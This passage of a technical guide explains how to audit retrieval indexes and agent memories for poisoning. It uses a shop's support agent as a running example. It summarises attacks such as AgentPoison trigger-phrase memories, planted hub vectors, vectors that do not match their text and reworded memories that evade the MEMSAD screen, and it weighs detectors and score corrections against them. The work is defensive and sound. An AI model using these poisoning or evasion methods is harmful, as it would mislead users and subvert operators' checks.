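A planted item can also lie far from ordinary queries and documents. It then has no effect until someone sends an unusual query whose vector lands nearby, for example because the query contains a rare phrase. Few other items lie in that region, so almost any such query retrieves the planted one.

In their AgentPoison attack, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted memories in a separate region of the embedding space. These memories made up less than 0.1% of the store but dominated retrieval for about 81% of queries containing a trigger phrase. The agents' accuracy on other queries fell by less than 1 percentage point on average.

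Ordinary tests are unlikely to reach such a cluster. If the phrase appears in one of every 10,000 customer requests, a random sample of 2,000 requests has an 82% chance of missing it. Good results on everyday queries don't rule out a cluster either, because the planted items are too far away to interfere with those queries. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) tested AgentPoison with both kinds of query. The success rate for retrieving planted memories was 25% with ordinary queries and 100% with queries containing the trigger.

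The auditor can find isolated clusters without knowing the phrase by comparing the stored items with one another. Suppose five planted memories lie close together. Each has four close neighbours, so its similarity to its third-nearest neighbour might be 0.95, while its similarity to its tenth-nearest is only 0.30. The sharp drop indicates a small, tight, isolated group. An auditor who checked only the third-nearest neighbour might conclude that the memories lie in a busy region, so the auditor should measure similarity to the *k*-th nearest neighbour for several values of *k*.

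Many of these groups will be harmless. For example, the shop's safety notices about lithium batteries might form one because they resemble each other and nothing else in the index. Reading the texts helps the auditor tell harmless groups from suspicious ones. A group is more suspicious if its texts have no obvious reason to lie together, such as memories of a refund, an address change and a complaint, especially if they share only an odd phrase. The auditor can then use the texts in a suspicious group as extra probe queries to see what the agent would retrieve.

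*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) argues that defences that look for unusual entries assume a forged memory will look different from a genuine one. Planted entries may look ordinary, or be so numerous that they become the norm. A geometric check can therefore flag items for review, but passing it doesn't show that an item is genuine.

### Comparing a stored vector with its text

A vector search doesn't check that a vector belongs to its text. Anyone with direct write access can therefore pair a harmless text with an unrelated vector, and a reviewer who reads only the text would find nothing wrong. The shop faces the same risk if it downloads a collection with ready-made embeddings.

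A digital signature on a record doesn't guarantee that its vector matches its text. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) points out that a signature proves who published a record, and a dishonest publisher can sign a vector unrelated to its text. The paper studies collections sent to small devices that work offline, but the same problem affects any index that accepts vectors from outside.

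The remedy is to embed the stored text again and compare the result with the stored vector. The auditor needs the same version of the embedding model and the same preparation of the text, including any instruction placed before it and the length at which the system cuts it off. The two vectors should then be nearly identical, though perhaps not exactly. Several harmless differences can separate them:

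| Difference between the two computations | Cosine similarity of the two vectors |
|---|---|
| None, in repeated runs on the same system | 1 |
| Different type of processor | 0.9999998 |
| Shorter number format (FP16) | 0.9999998 |
| Coarser number format (BF16) | 0.99998 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, with the model all-MiniLM-L6 | Typically 0.956, and as low as 0.898 |

The figures for different processors and 8-bit arithmetic come from Feretzakis and Papaspyridis. The others come from *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), converted from distances to cosines assuming the vectors have length 1. In that paper's tests, three embedding models gave identical vectors in five repeated runs, but changing the number format always altered the vectors slightly.

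The version record should also include the hardware. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026), runs on two different models of graphics processor gave different results. A repeat eleven days later, on a second machine with the same model of processor, reproduced every vector exactly. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also found that the number of texts processed together can change the last digits of the vectors' values.

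Suppose the shop has used both BF16 and ordinary 32-bit numbers over the years. A tolerance of 0.99995 would accept either, and the auditor might find:

| Record | Cosine of stored and recomputed vectors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | 0.9999998 | Rounding |
| Delivery times | 0.99998 | Rounding, from the BF16 format |
| Supplier's page on phone cases | 0.61 | The vector came from something other than this text |
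| All 400 pages imported in March | 0.35 to 0.80 | A different model version, or different preparation of the text |

The March pages probably don't indicate an attack, because the whole batch failed together. The auditor can test this by embedding the pages again with the model version in use at the time. If the new vectors match the stored ones, the shop still has a fault to repair, since searches that mix embeddings from different versions don't work well. When Li and colleagues searched the same documents with queries embedded by two versions of BGE, the top-ten results overlapped by only 48% to 64%. With two versions of GTE, the results didn't overlap at all.

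### How much difference to allow

Any tolerance lets an attacker change a vector by up to that amount without being detected. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measure how much this matters by converting similarities into angles. If the refund policy lies 40° from a customer's query and the next document 43°, the margin is 3°. An attacker would have to move the second document's vector by more than 3° to rank it first. A check with a tolerance below 3° would catch that change, but one with a wider tolerance could miss it. An attacker could therefore affect the share of queries whose margins are smaller than the tolerance.

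They computed this share for questions on 950 Wikipedia passages, using the model BGE-M3 and counting only questions for which the correct passage ranked first:

| Tolerance (cosine) | Angle | Queries exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2% |
| 0.99995 | 0.6° | About 5% |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 24.6% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 74.9% |

Even a threshold of 0.99 would leave three quarters of these queries exposed. These figures are for an attacker who picks the best vector to alter for each query, and one altered index couldn't affect all those queries at once. At the smallest angles, the document that moves ahead may be a near-copy of the correct one, and the swap would then do little harm. The auditor can calculate the shop's own margins from its query log without altering any vectors.

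Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also tested the effect on answers, using a small language model on a Raspberry Pi. They added a note falsely stating that the requested information wasn't available, and gave it a vector that stayed within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.999, the note reached the model's context for 2% of questions, and correct answers fell from 75% to 74%. With a tolerance of 0.904, loose enough to accept almost all honest vectors from 8-bit arithmetic, the note reached the context for 94% of questions, and correct answers fell to 39%.

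Compressed indexes pose a related difficulty. To save space, many databases store each vector as a short code that can only be decoded into an approximation of the original. Across five collections and two models, a tolerance wide enough to accept every legitimate approximation exposed 2% to 15% of queries with 8-bit codes and 55% to 89% with 4-bit codes. With product quantisation, a stronger form of compression, it exposed nearly all of them.

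For such indexes, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend compressing the recomputed vector in the same way and comparing the codes. Small rounding differences rarely change a code, so the comparison can be almost exact. The auditor allows a neighbouring code only where the recomputed value lies on the boundary between two codes, and then overwrites the stored code with the recomputed one. This check accepted every honest vector in their samples on three kinds of hardware. The auditor must get the table that defines the codes from a trusted source, because whoever controls it can change what each code means.

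Replacing all the stored vectors with recomputed ones would also undo any tampering. But the shop would then never learn about the tampering, so it should first compare the stored vectors with the recomputed ones and record any differences.

### What re-embedding costs and what it misses

Li and colleagues agree that re-embedding a whole collection with a new model would remove planted vectors, but consider it too expensive to do often. An occasional check seems affordable based on their own figures. They estimate that embedding 138 million passages would cost about $166 with OpenAI's smaller embedding model and about $1,079 with its larger one. A small index takes little time to re-embed. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis embedded 57,638 documents with all-MiniLM-L6 on a laptop's processor in 277 seconds. At that rate, the shop's 10,000 chunks would probably take less than a minute.

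In a very large index, the auditor could start with a random sample. If 1% of the vectors don't match their texts, a sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten vectors in a million are mismatched, the same sample would almost certainly miss them. The auditor can avoid this problem for new items by checking each one when it arrives, and can prioritize older items that are hubs or lie near an empty centre.

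Re-embedding catches a vector that no text produced, such as one computed directly at the centre of a cluster. It also catches a vector copied from another document, or one that wasn't updated when someone edited its text. It doesn't catch a text written so that the embedding model itself places it in the chosen spot. The passages in the Harry Potter test and AgentPoison's memories were of this kind, so their stored vectors would match their texts.

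The comparison can also miss tampering if the embedding model itself has been altered, because the model would reproduce its own altered vectors. The auditor therefore needs a trusted copy of the model, with a checksum to confirm that nobody has changed it. A match shows only that the vector is the one the model produces for the text. The text may still be false or contain hidden instructions.

### Turning a vector back into text

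When a vector doesn't match its text, or the text is missing, the auditor can most easily find out what the vector represents by listing the stored items and past queries closest to it. If the vector attached to the phone-case page lies among complaints about damaged parcels, the agent could retrieve that page instead of the refund policy when customers make such complaints.

Embedding inversion, which reconstructs a text from its vector, offers another clue. In vec2text, a method from 2023, one network drafts a text from the vector. The system embeds this draft, and a second network revises it based on how far the draft's vector is from the original. The system repeats the revision several times. In the best setting reported that year, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

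*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adapted the method to two commercial embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces, the method exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and 31.6% and 18.5% with Mistral's model. Results were weaker on computer code. For ordinary prose, even the inexact reconstructions were generally close to the originals.

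These texts are far shorter than the chunks in a typical index, so an auditor should expect to recover a hint about the subject, not the full text. The method also needs networks trained for each embedding model. For the OpenAI model, training took Elaasar and Lopes about 62 hours on five graphics processors. That is hard to justify for a single suspicious record but may be worthwhile for a company that audits many indexes built with the same model.

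The inversion networks will produce text even for a vector that no text created, so a fluent result doesn't show that the vector came from a text. The auditor should embed the reconstruction and compare it with the original vector. If the similarity is 0.95, the reconstruction is a reasonable guide to which queries would retrieve the item. A similarity of 0.60 could mean that no natural text embeds near the vector, or that the inversion failed. Running the same test on 100 ordinary records of similar length would show how often inversion fails on vectors that did come from text.

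Inversion also makes stored vectors sensitive data. A shop that deletes its customers' messages but keeps the embeddings may still hold recoverable names, addresses or medical details. The vectors and any copies the auditor makes therefore need the same access controls as the messages.

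## Screening new items and correcting similarity scores

A scan finds a hub only after the agent could have read it. If the shop scans its index every Monday, a page planted on Tuesday can influence conversations for six days. The shop could instead test each new item before the agent can retrieve it, and hold suspicious ones for review. Or it could admit everything and change how the search computes similarity, so that an item gains less from a central position. Holding items takes reviewers' time and delays useful documents, while changing the scores affects every search.

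### How an admission gate works

The screen that Pathak and Sharma tried on topic hubs is an admission gate. It predicts how many queries would retrieve a new item if the shop added it:

1. The shop chooses *M* probe queries and embeds them.
2. For each probe query *q*ⱼ, the gate records the similarity of the *k*-th nearest stored item. This is the threshold τⱼ, and a new item has to beat it to enter that query's top-k.
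3. The gate embeds the new item *d* and computes the share of thresholds it beats:

$$h(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[d\cdot q_j > \tau_j\right]$$

4. If *h*(*d*) is at or below a fixed limit, the item joins the index and the gate updates the thresholds. Otherwise, the item goes into quarantine for a person to review.

The bracket counts 1 when the item beats the threshold and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose the shop uses five probe queries, *k* is 3, and a supplier submits a new page:

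| Probe query | Similarity of the third-nearest document | Similarity of the new page | Enters the top three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel arrived damaged | 0.79 | 0.74 | No |
| Parcel is late | 0.81 | 0.70 | No |
| Change my address | 0.72 | 0.69 | No |
| Length of warranty | 0.68 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Battery recycling | 0.45 | 0.52 | Yes |

The page's similarity scores exceed two of the five thresholds, so *h* is 40%. Its lowest score, 0.52 for the recycling query, still exceeds that query's threshold because the index has so little on recycling.

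Pathak and Sharma used 5,571 probe queries and 100,000 documents, with *k* = 10. On average, a document appears in the results of 0.6 of those queries. They scored 5,000 ordinary documents and set the limit at the rate that 1% of them exceeded, which was 0.07%, or about four queries. They fixed this limit before testing any planted items, and built those items from queries outside the probe set.

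The gate added little delay. Embedding a document took 26.4 milliseconds and inserting it into the index took 2.0. The gate's two steps, scoring the document and updating the thresholds, took 0.18 and 0.72 milliseconds, or 3.1% of the total. The gate's share is larger when the vectors already exist. With eight processes inserting existing vectors at once, the gate cut the number of documents added per second by 29%.

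### What the gate holds by mistake

The gate caught all 24 hubs aimed at queries in general. Those hubs were vectors placed directly in the embedding space, and real text can only approximate a chosen vector. When Pathak and Sharma tested hubs made of text, the gate caught an average of 91% over five runs (range 79% to 100%). The texts weren't fluent, which would give a reviewer another clue.

False alarms depended heavily on the kind of document:

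| Harmless documents | Tested | Held | Share held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hubs (the 1% retrieved most often) | 1,000 | 862 | 86.2% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1,500 | 16 | 1.1% |
| Randomly chosen documents | 2,000 | 24 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia passages on other subjects | 1,500 | 0 | 0% |

A document can therefore be general in content without being a hub, and the gate lets most such documents through. But it holds back nearly all natural hubs, which may be the documents customers need most.

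Even a 1.2% false-alarm rate quarantines many harmless documents when planted ones are rare. If 5 of 100,000 documents are planted, the gate holds about 1,200 harmless ones, so if it also catches all five planted ones, only 0.4% of the quarantined documents are planted. If the shop screens only new material, at 20 pages a day, the gate holds a harmless page about every four days. The 1,200 false alarms occur when the shop runs its whole index through the gate, for example after changing the embedding model.

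Raising the limit would release most natural hubs from the pile, since their hub rates were far below those of the strongest planted hubs. It would also let through more of the weaker planted hubs, so the right limit depends on how much harm the shop expects from an item that only a few customers see.

More probe queries might fix the gate's failure on TREC-COVID, the isolated medical collection, but Pathak and Sharma didn't test this. A gate that examines items one at a time may also miss several that work together. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) found that even the best classifier for new uploads caught only 4.2% of such groups at a 1% false-positive rate, because the groups looked like legitimate uploads on a niche subject. A check during retrieval, which also had access to users' queries, caught all of them at the same false-positive rate.

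### The disagreement over scanning by topic

Published results conflict on whether screening each topic separately helps catch items aimed at one subject. Cisco's *Adversarial Hubness Detector* went from finding 0% of topic hubs to 100% when it scanned one domain at a time. Pathak and Sharma's per-topic gate, however, caught no more hubs than their global one.

Review budgets explain much of the difference. Cisco's test collection contained 10 planted topic hubs and 15 harmless hubs that many kinds of query retrieved. The review budget was ten items, and harmless hubs took all ten places. On average, the planted hubs still scored higher than 99.5% of the ordinary items. In a collection of 5,000, the size used in the detector's other tests, about 25 ordinary items would rank above a typical planted hub. Reviewing ten items would then find no planted hubs, but reviewing 50 might find most of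 them.

Pathak and Sharma's gate uses a fixed limit instead of a budget, so a harmless hub above the limit can't push a planted hub below it. When they ran Cisco's detector on their own documents, with at least 400 reviews, its global mode found every planted hub, so the per-topic mode couldn't do better.

Pathak and Sharma suggest that per-topic scanning helps only when a topic is isolated, because a global count already reveals hubs for other topics. But on TREC-COVID, their most isolated collection, per-topic scanning did worse than the global count. The genuine documents there were already concentrated, which raised the level that counted as normal.

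Scanning by topic also adds noise. Pathak and Sharma's probe queries covered 328 topics, with about 15 queries per topic, so one extra retrieval changes an item's rate within a topic by more than 6 percentage points. With the MiniLM model, the per-topic gate held 33% of the definitions and overviews. It detected 85% of text hubs on average, compared with 91% for the global gate.

The shop could use a global gate for new items and run separate scans only for a few isolated collections, such as the battery safety notices. Each separate scan would need its own review budget and enough probe queries to make the counts reliable.

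### MEMSAD, a screen for agent memory

An agent's memory of one user often has only a few hundred entries, and the agent adds to it during conversations. Gowda's screen for this setting, MEMSAD, flags new memories that are unusually close to recent queries. A planted memory has to lie near a future query to be retrieved, so this closeness can reveal it.

The basic score of a new memory *c* is its highest cosine similarity to any query in the recent history *H*:

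$$s(c) = \max_{q\in H}\cos(c,q)$$

Gowda recommends scoring a memory by averaging this maximum with the memory's mean similarity to all the recent queries. MEMSAD rejects the memory if its score exceeds μ + 2σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of trusted memories. Suppose a new memory has similarities of 0.82, 0.40, 0.34 and 0.32 to four recent queries. The maximum is 0.82 and the mean is 0.47, so the combined score is 0.645. If the scores of trusted memories average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the limit is 0.56 and MEMSAD rejects the new memory.

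The basic score is hard to lower without cost because retrieval uses the same cosine. Let *R* be the memory's similarity to its nearest recent query, and let the detection score *D* be any increasing function *g* of *R*. Then

$$\nabla D = g'(R)\,\nabla R, \qquad g'(R) > 0$$

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Here both gradients point the same way, so any small movement of the vector that lowers the detection score also lowers the similarity used to retrieve the memory. This holds for the combined score only under an additional assumption.

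Lowering a memory's similarity score doesn't always remove it from the top-k, because that also depends on the other memories' scores. Gowda therefore guarantees detection only when the planted memory's similarity to the target query exceeds that of every trusted memory by a large enough margin. The guarantee also assumes that the recent queries include the targeted one, that the trusted memories are clean, and that nobody has manipulated the query history.

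The argument is about moving a text's vector, so it doesn't cover rewording that leaves the vector almost unchanged. Such rewording can shift the text's score slightly without lowering its rank. In Gowda's test, 80% to 100% of reworded memories escaped detection, depending on the attack, and the agent retrieved them as often as before.

Much of that failure came from detection that was already weak before any rewording. In the main test, MEMSAD caught 40% of the memories planted by the MINJA attack, 20% of those planted by the InjecMEM attack and none from the AgentPoison attack. It caught every AgentPoison memory when Gowda calibrated it with queries containing the trigger phrase, but a real defender wouldn't normally know the phrase. Gowda also reports that MINJA's margin after rewording was 0.13, still above the 0.08 that is enough to guarantee detection. That is hard to reconcile with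 80% of the reworded MINJA memories escaping, so an auditor should rely more on the measured detection rates than on the guarantee.

There were no false alarms in 20 trials of 1,000 entries each. Gowda also reports perfect detection for a combination of defences, but it doesn't include MEMSAD's score. Half the combination's weight comes from a hidden statistical mark that the system adds to every legitimate memory. The mark helps little when an agent saves memories automatically and bypasses the step that adds it, as the shop's agent might.

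### The direction in which a planted document departs from a query

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, describe a detector that they presented at the ICML conference in 2025. They noticed that the vector of a planted document was roughly the vector of its target query plus a shift at right angles to it. Under the dot product, such a shift costs the document nothing:

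$$q\cdot(q+v) = q\cdot q + q\cdot v \approx \|q\|^2 \quad\text{when } q\cdot v \approx 0$$

For example, if the query is (3, 0) and the shift is (0, 2), the planted document is at (3, 2) and its dot product with the query is 9, which equals the query's dot product with itself. A genuine document at (1, 3) is 72° from the query and has a dot product of 3. Genuine documents are that far away in some systems. With the Contriever model and a collection of medical textbooks, the five nearest documents were about 70° from the query on average. Across 225 combinations of medical collection, embedding model, question set and planted information, the planted document reached the top two for 58% to 100% of its target queries.

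The planted documents also lay in directions where genuine documents vary little, and the detector looks for this. It takes a set of clean documents for the queries the shop wants to protect, and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix *S*. It then measures a new document *x* by its squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a departure as larger if clean documents rarely vary in that direction:

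$$s(x) = (x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma_\beta^{-1}(x-\mu), \qquad \Sigma_\beta = (1-\beta)S + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S)}{m}\,I$$

*m* is the number of dimensions, Tr(*S*) is the total variance and *I* is the identity matrix. The second formula, called shrinkage, mixes in equal variance in every direction, because a small sample may show almost none in some directions by chance. Suppose clean documents have a variance of 4 along one direction and 0.01 along another. Without shrinkage, a document one unit from the mean scores 0.25 in the first direction and 100 in the second. With β at 0.1, the scores are 0.26 and 4.8, so the second is still higher but by much less.

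The detector flags any document that scores higher than 95% of clean documents. In almost all of Xian and colleagues' tests, it separated planted documents from clean ones nearly perfectly, and it caught more than 95% of passages from PoisonedRAG. A simpler check on vector length worked for Contriever but not in general.

However, the threshold by design also flags about 5% of clean documents. Screening 100,000 clean documents would hold back about 5,000, four times as many as the admission gate would. A genuine document on a new subject could also look unusual because the clean set contains nothing like it. The detector therefore suits a narrow group of important queries, such as those about large refunds, for which the shop can maintain a set of checked documents.

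### Changing the scores

Centring is the simplest correction. The system subtracts the collection's centroid from every stored vector and every query, then scales the results to length 1. In the earlier example of four items around an empty centre at (0, 0, 2), subtraction moves the items to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0). An item planted at the centre moves to (0, 0, 0) and has no direction. An item planted slightly off-centre would instead point in an arbitrary direction and resemble only the queries that lie in that direction.

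Local rescaling leaves the vectors alone and penalises items that are close to everything around them. A well-known version is cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS:

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(q,d) = 2\cos(q,d) - r(q) - r(d)$$

Here *r*(*d*) is the item's average similarity to its nearest queries, and *r*(*q*) is the query's average similarity to its nearest items. Suppose the general terms of sale have a similarity of 0.72 to a customer's complaint and the refund policy has 0.68. If *r*(*d*) is 0.70 for the general terms and 0.55 for the refund policy, the corrected scores are 0.74 and 0.81 before subtracting *r*(*q*), which is the same for both, so the refund policy now ranks first. Another method, Mutual Proximity, also adjusts distances according to each item's neighbourhood.

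Li and colleagues tested three corrections against their Black-Hole Attack. Centring with normalisation was one. Z-score normalisation standardises the numbers within each vector, and noHub recomputes the vectors' positions to spread them more evenly. Each cell below gives the share of top-ten places held by planted vectors, followed by the search's recall:

| Collection | Z-score | Centring | noHub |
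|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 83.13% / 85.83% | 1.66% / 58.65% | 0.71% / 5.45% |
| MS MARCO | 65.36% / 89.67% | 12.25% / 76.70% | 13.91% / 11.38% |
| Natural Questions | 68.66% / 87.48% | 10.00% / 66.78% | 47.27% / 10.44% |

Without any correction, planted vectors held 53% to 77% of the places in the search results in the main tests with the same embedding model. Z-score normalisation gave no protection, and noHub made the search almost useless. Centring removed most of the planted results, but recall was only 59% to 77%.

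How bad that is depends on what recall measures. Studies of vector databases usually count how many of the original nearest neighbours a search still returns. By that definition, a corrected search scores badly whenever it returns different documents, even if they are better. Tests by Jung and colleagues showed that a related correction can improve a ranking. The shop should therefore test centring with queries whose correct documents it already knows, and count how often those documents reach the language model.

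Corrections are also less reliable against items aimed at a single topic. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* calls them insufficient on their own in that case and suggests combining them with detection. For example, the search can subtract a penalty from the score of an item a scan has flagged. It can still return the item for queries the item matches very well, and ordinary documents keep their scores.

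### Choosing a response

An admission gate suits an index that grows slowly and accepts documents from outsiders. It doesn't change how existing searches work, and a reviewer can release a document it held by mistake. Score correction is a better fit when natural hubs cause most of the problems. Rescaling can stop the general terms of sale from displacing the refund policy without removing either document, whereas a gate would only send the general terms to a reviewer.

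Hybrid search, which combines vector similarity with keyword matching, also makes position in the embedding space matter less. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 for each query and combined them:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,v + (1-\alpha)\,b$$

where *v* is the vector score and *b* the keyword score. With α at 0.7, a planted page with a vector score of 1.0 and a keyword score of 0.1 gets 0.73. A refund policy with scores of 0.8 and 0.9 gets 0.83 and ranks higher.

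Thornton tested 50 attacks, each using a pair of planted documents, on a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security. Vector search returned both documents in the top five results in 38% of cases. Hybrid search never did, with α at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. When attacks were designed for both kinds of search, hybrid search retrieved both documents in all 25 trials. The reported success rate for these attacks was lower, at 20% to 44%, because success also required the documents to stay out of most ordinary results. By this stricter definition, attacks on plain vector search had succeeded only 6% of the time.

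Keyword search therefore helps against items that rely on vector position alone, but much less against text that also shares the query's words. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) likewise found that planted text matching the query could disturb keyword rankings and shift hybrid ones. Thornton didn't measure how hybrid search affects ordinary results, so the shop would need to test that itself.

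Provenance checks trace where an item came from, so they can distinguish cases that geometry can't, such as a natural hub and a planted one with the same retrieval count. Used alone, they can also reject harmless items. Pathak and Sharma calculate that a rule rejecting every untrusted source would keep false alarms to 1% only if at least 99% of harmless documents came from sources the shop already trusted. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports that a list of approved documents was the most effective defence tested, but it couldn't distinguish a planted new document from a genuine amendment to the regulations.

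Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe VectorPin, a scheme that signs each vector together with its text and the name of the embedding model. The signature reveals any later change but, like other signatures, doesn't protect against a dishonest signer.

Using provenance to adjust the ranking is harder than it sounds. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plainly worded false statements to an agent's memory. These made up 1.2% of the memory's contents, and the agent's accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85% to 30%. A screen that checked the content of new memories rejected none of the 360 false ones, because nothing in the text showed they were false.

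The memory system also ranked entries from untrusted sources lower, but the default penalty made no measurable difference. It could offset a similarity advantage of at most 0.175, while the false memories had gained 0.32 by resembling the questions. A larger penalty raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a collection where most untrusted entries were harmless. In another collection, the correct answers came from untrusted sources. On all 120 questions, the penalty pushed out every memory the agent needed, and accuracy fell to 4%.

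Karunanidhi therefore suggests limiting how many places untrusted items can take, without changing their scores. The shop could give suppliers' pages at most one of the three places in the agent's results. A planted page then couldn't fill the whole context, and a genuine supplier's page could still reach a customer who needs it. Karunanidhi hasn't yet built or tested this design.

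## Looking inside the embedding model to explain a retrieval

A retrieval count can show that a supplier's page on phone cases appears in a fifth of the shop's searches, but not why a complaint about a broken parcel retrieves that page. The auditor can't read the reason directly from the embeddings either, because their numbers have no labels. Finding out what the model treats as similar in the page and the complaint might help the auditor distinguish a natural hub from a planted one.

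An auditor may look inside the model for any of three purposes. To explain one match, the auditor lists the properties that make the query and document similar. To find a general preference, the auditor looks for a property that the model favours across many queries, such as the gender and political preferences that Kim and colleagues trained into their model. To prove a cause, the auditor has to change something inside the vector or the network and check whether the score changes. None of these methods reveals anyone's intentions, because a planted page about refunds may match a question about refunds for the same reasons as the shop's own policy.

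### Rewriting an embedding as named features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a small number of active features. Its encoder turns an embedding *x* into a sparse code *z*, a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. Its decoder then builds a copy of the embedding from the code:

$$z = \sigma(Wx + v), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j w_j$$

Training sets the matrix *W* and the vectors *v*, *b* and *w*ⱼ. The function σ keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each feature *j* has a direction *w*ⱼ, and *z*ⱼ measures how strongly the feature is present. The bias *b* is a fixed vector included in every reconstruction *x̂*. The difference *x* − *x̂* is the reconstruction error.

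The autoencoder learns from a large number of ordinary embeddings, and it has to keep the error small while using few features. One design, which *Latent Terms* (2026) describes, adds a penalty on the total activation to the squared error:

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

Many newer autoencoders have no such penalty and simply limit how many features can be active.

The features have no names at first, so researchers collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model to describe what those texts share. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) uses this method to describe the strongest feature of a passage about incomes and prices in the 1960s as "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960". The description summarises only the texts the language model was given, so the feature may also respond to something the description leaves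 out.

An autoencoder trained on whole embeddings needs only the vector as input, so the auditor can run it on every item in an index, including items whose text is missing or doesn't match the vector.

### Splitting a similarity score into parts

Because a reconstruction is a sum, a similarity score splits into parts. Let the query have activations *a*ᵢ and error *e*_q, and the document activations *c*ⱼ and error *e*_d:

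$$q = b + \sum_i a_i w_i + e_q, \qquad d = b + \sum_j c_j w_j + e_d$$

Multiplying these out gives

$$q\cdot d = \sum_{i,j} a_i c_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j) + \Big[\|b\|^2 + \sum_i a_i\, b\cdot w_i + \sum_j c_j\, b\cdot w_j\Big] + \Big[q\cdot d - \hat{q}\cdot\hat{d}\Big]$$

The first sum covers every pair of features, one from the query and one from the document. The first bracket is the bias's contribution, and the last bracket is what the reconstructions miss. If the vectors have length 1, the total is their cosine similarity.

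Suppose an autoencoder for the shop had just three features, with these activations:

| Feature | Customer's complaint | Refund policy | Page on phone cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Refunds | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Customer service in general | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Let each feature's direction have length 1. Damaged goods and refunds are related subjects, so let their directions have a dot product of 0.5. All the other directions are at right angles, including the bias, whose squared length is 0.20. The scores then split as follows:

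| Part of the score | Refund policy | Page on phone cases |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods in both texts | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Refunds in both texts | 0.24 | 0 |
| Customer service in both texts | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Damaged goods in one text, refunds in the other | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bias | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reconstruction error | −0.01 | 0.37 |
| Total | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The page on phone cases ranks first, but its features account for only 0.24 of its score, and almost half of the score is reconstruction error. That is a reason to look closer, but it isn't evidence that someone planted the page, since an autoencoder trained without any texts about phone cases might leave just as much unexplained.

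A list of shared features would also have left out 0.19 of the refund policy's score, which came from two different but related features. The bias adds the same amount to both documents in this example, but in a real model it may point partly along some features, and then its contribution would vary between documents. The bias is probably close to the average embedding, so a document near the middle of a crowded collection could score higher because of it without sharing any named subject with the query.

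### How much of a retriever the features capture

Park and colleagues trained autoencoders on SimLM embeddings of about 8.8 million passages and 500,000 queries from MS MARCO. Each autoencoder had 32 times as many features as the embeddings had dimensions. They then searched with the reconstructed embeddings instead of the originals and scored the results by MRR@10, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage, counting 0 if none is in the top ten.

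To test whether the features had clear meanings, the researchers showed a language model ten passages, nine that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't, and asked it to pick out the one that didn't. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

| Active features per text | MRR@10 | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.411 | – |
| 32 | 0.328 | 85.9% |
| 48 | 0.338 | 82.9% |
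| 64 | 0.347 | 80.8% |
| 128 | 0.371 | 76.4% |

Reconstructing the embeddings from the most interpretable features lowered the retriever's score by a fifth, and even the most accurate reconstruction lowered it by a tenth. An auditor investigating why one result narrowly outranked another, for example by 0.81 to 0.78, therefore needs to check that the reconstructed vectors produce the same ranking. If they don't, the features can't fully explain the original ranking.

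People given descriptions of one passage's features picked that passage out from ten candidates 94.3% of the time. They also predicted which of two passages SimLM would rank higher. In the test most relevant to an auditor, SimLM had ranked a wrong passage in its top 1,000 and the correct passage lower, and people predicted that order in 92.1% of cases. Park and colleagues' main results don't include people who saw only the texts, so it is hard to tell how much the features helped. The tests also used only ordinary passages.

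An audit of hubs would need to change one of their choices. They gave less weight to features that are active in many passages, because such features tend to be abstract and hard to interpret. The weight is roughly the natural logarithm of the ratio of all passages to those that activate the feature. A feature active in half the passages gets a weight of 0.7, while one active in a thousandth gets 6.9. But a general page may match many queries because of these common features, so the auditor should also look at the unweighted activations.

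Park and colleagues also built a search that matches features directly, as a keyword search matches words. Its best version scored 0.368. The shared features fully explain each retrieval because the search compares nothing else, so a team that needs to account for every retrieval might accept the lower score. The team would still rely on a language model's summary of what each feature means, and Park and colleagues warn that autoencoder features are incomplete and depend on the training data.

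### Testing an explanation by editing the vector

A feature can be active in both texts and still have little effect on their similarity. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, tested this by removing the shared features from the document's original embedding and comparing it with the query again. The edit is

$$d' = d - P(d-b)$$

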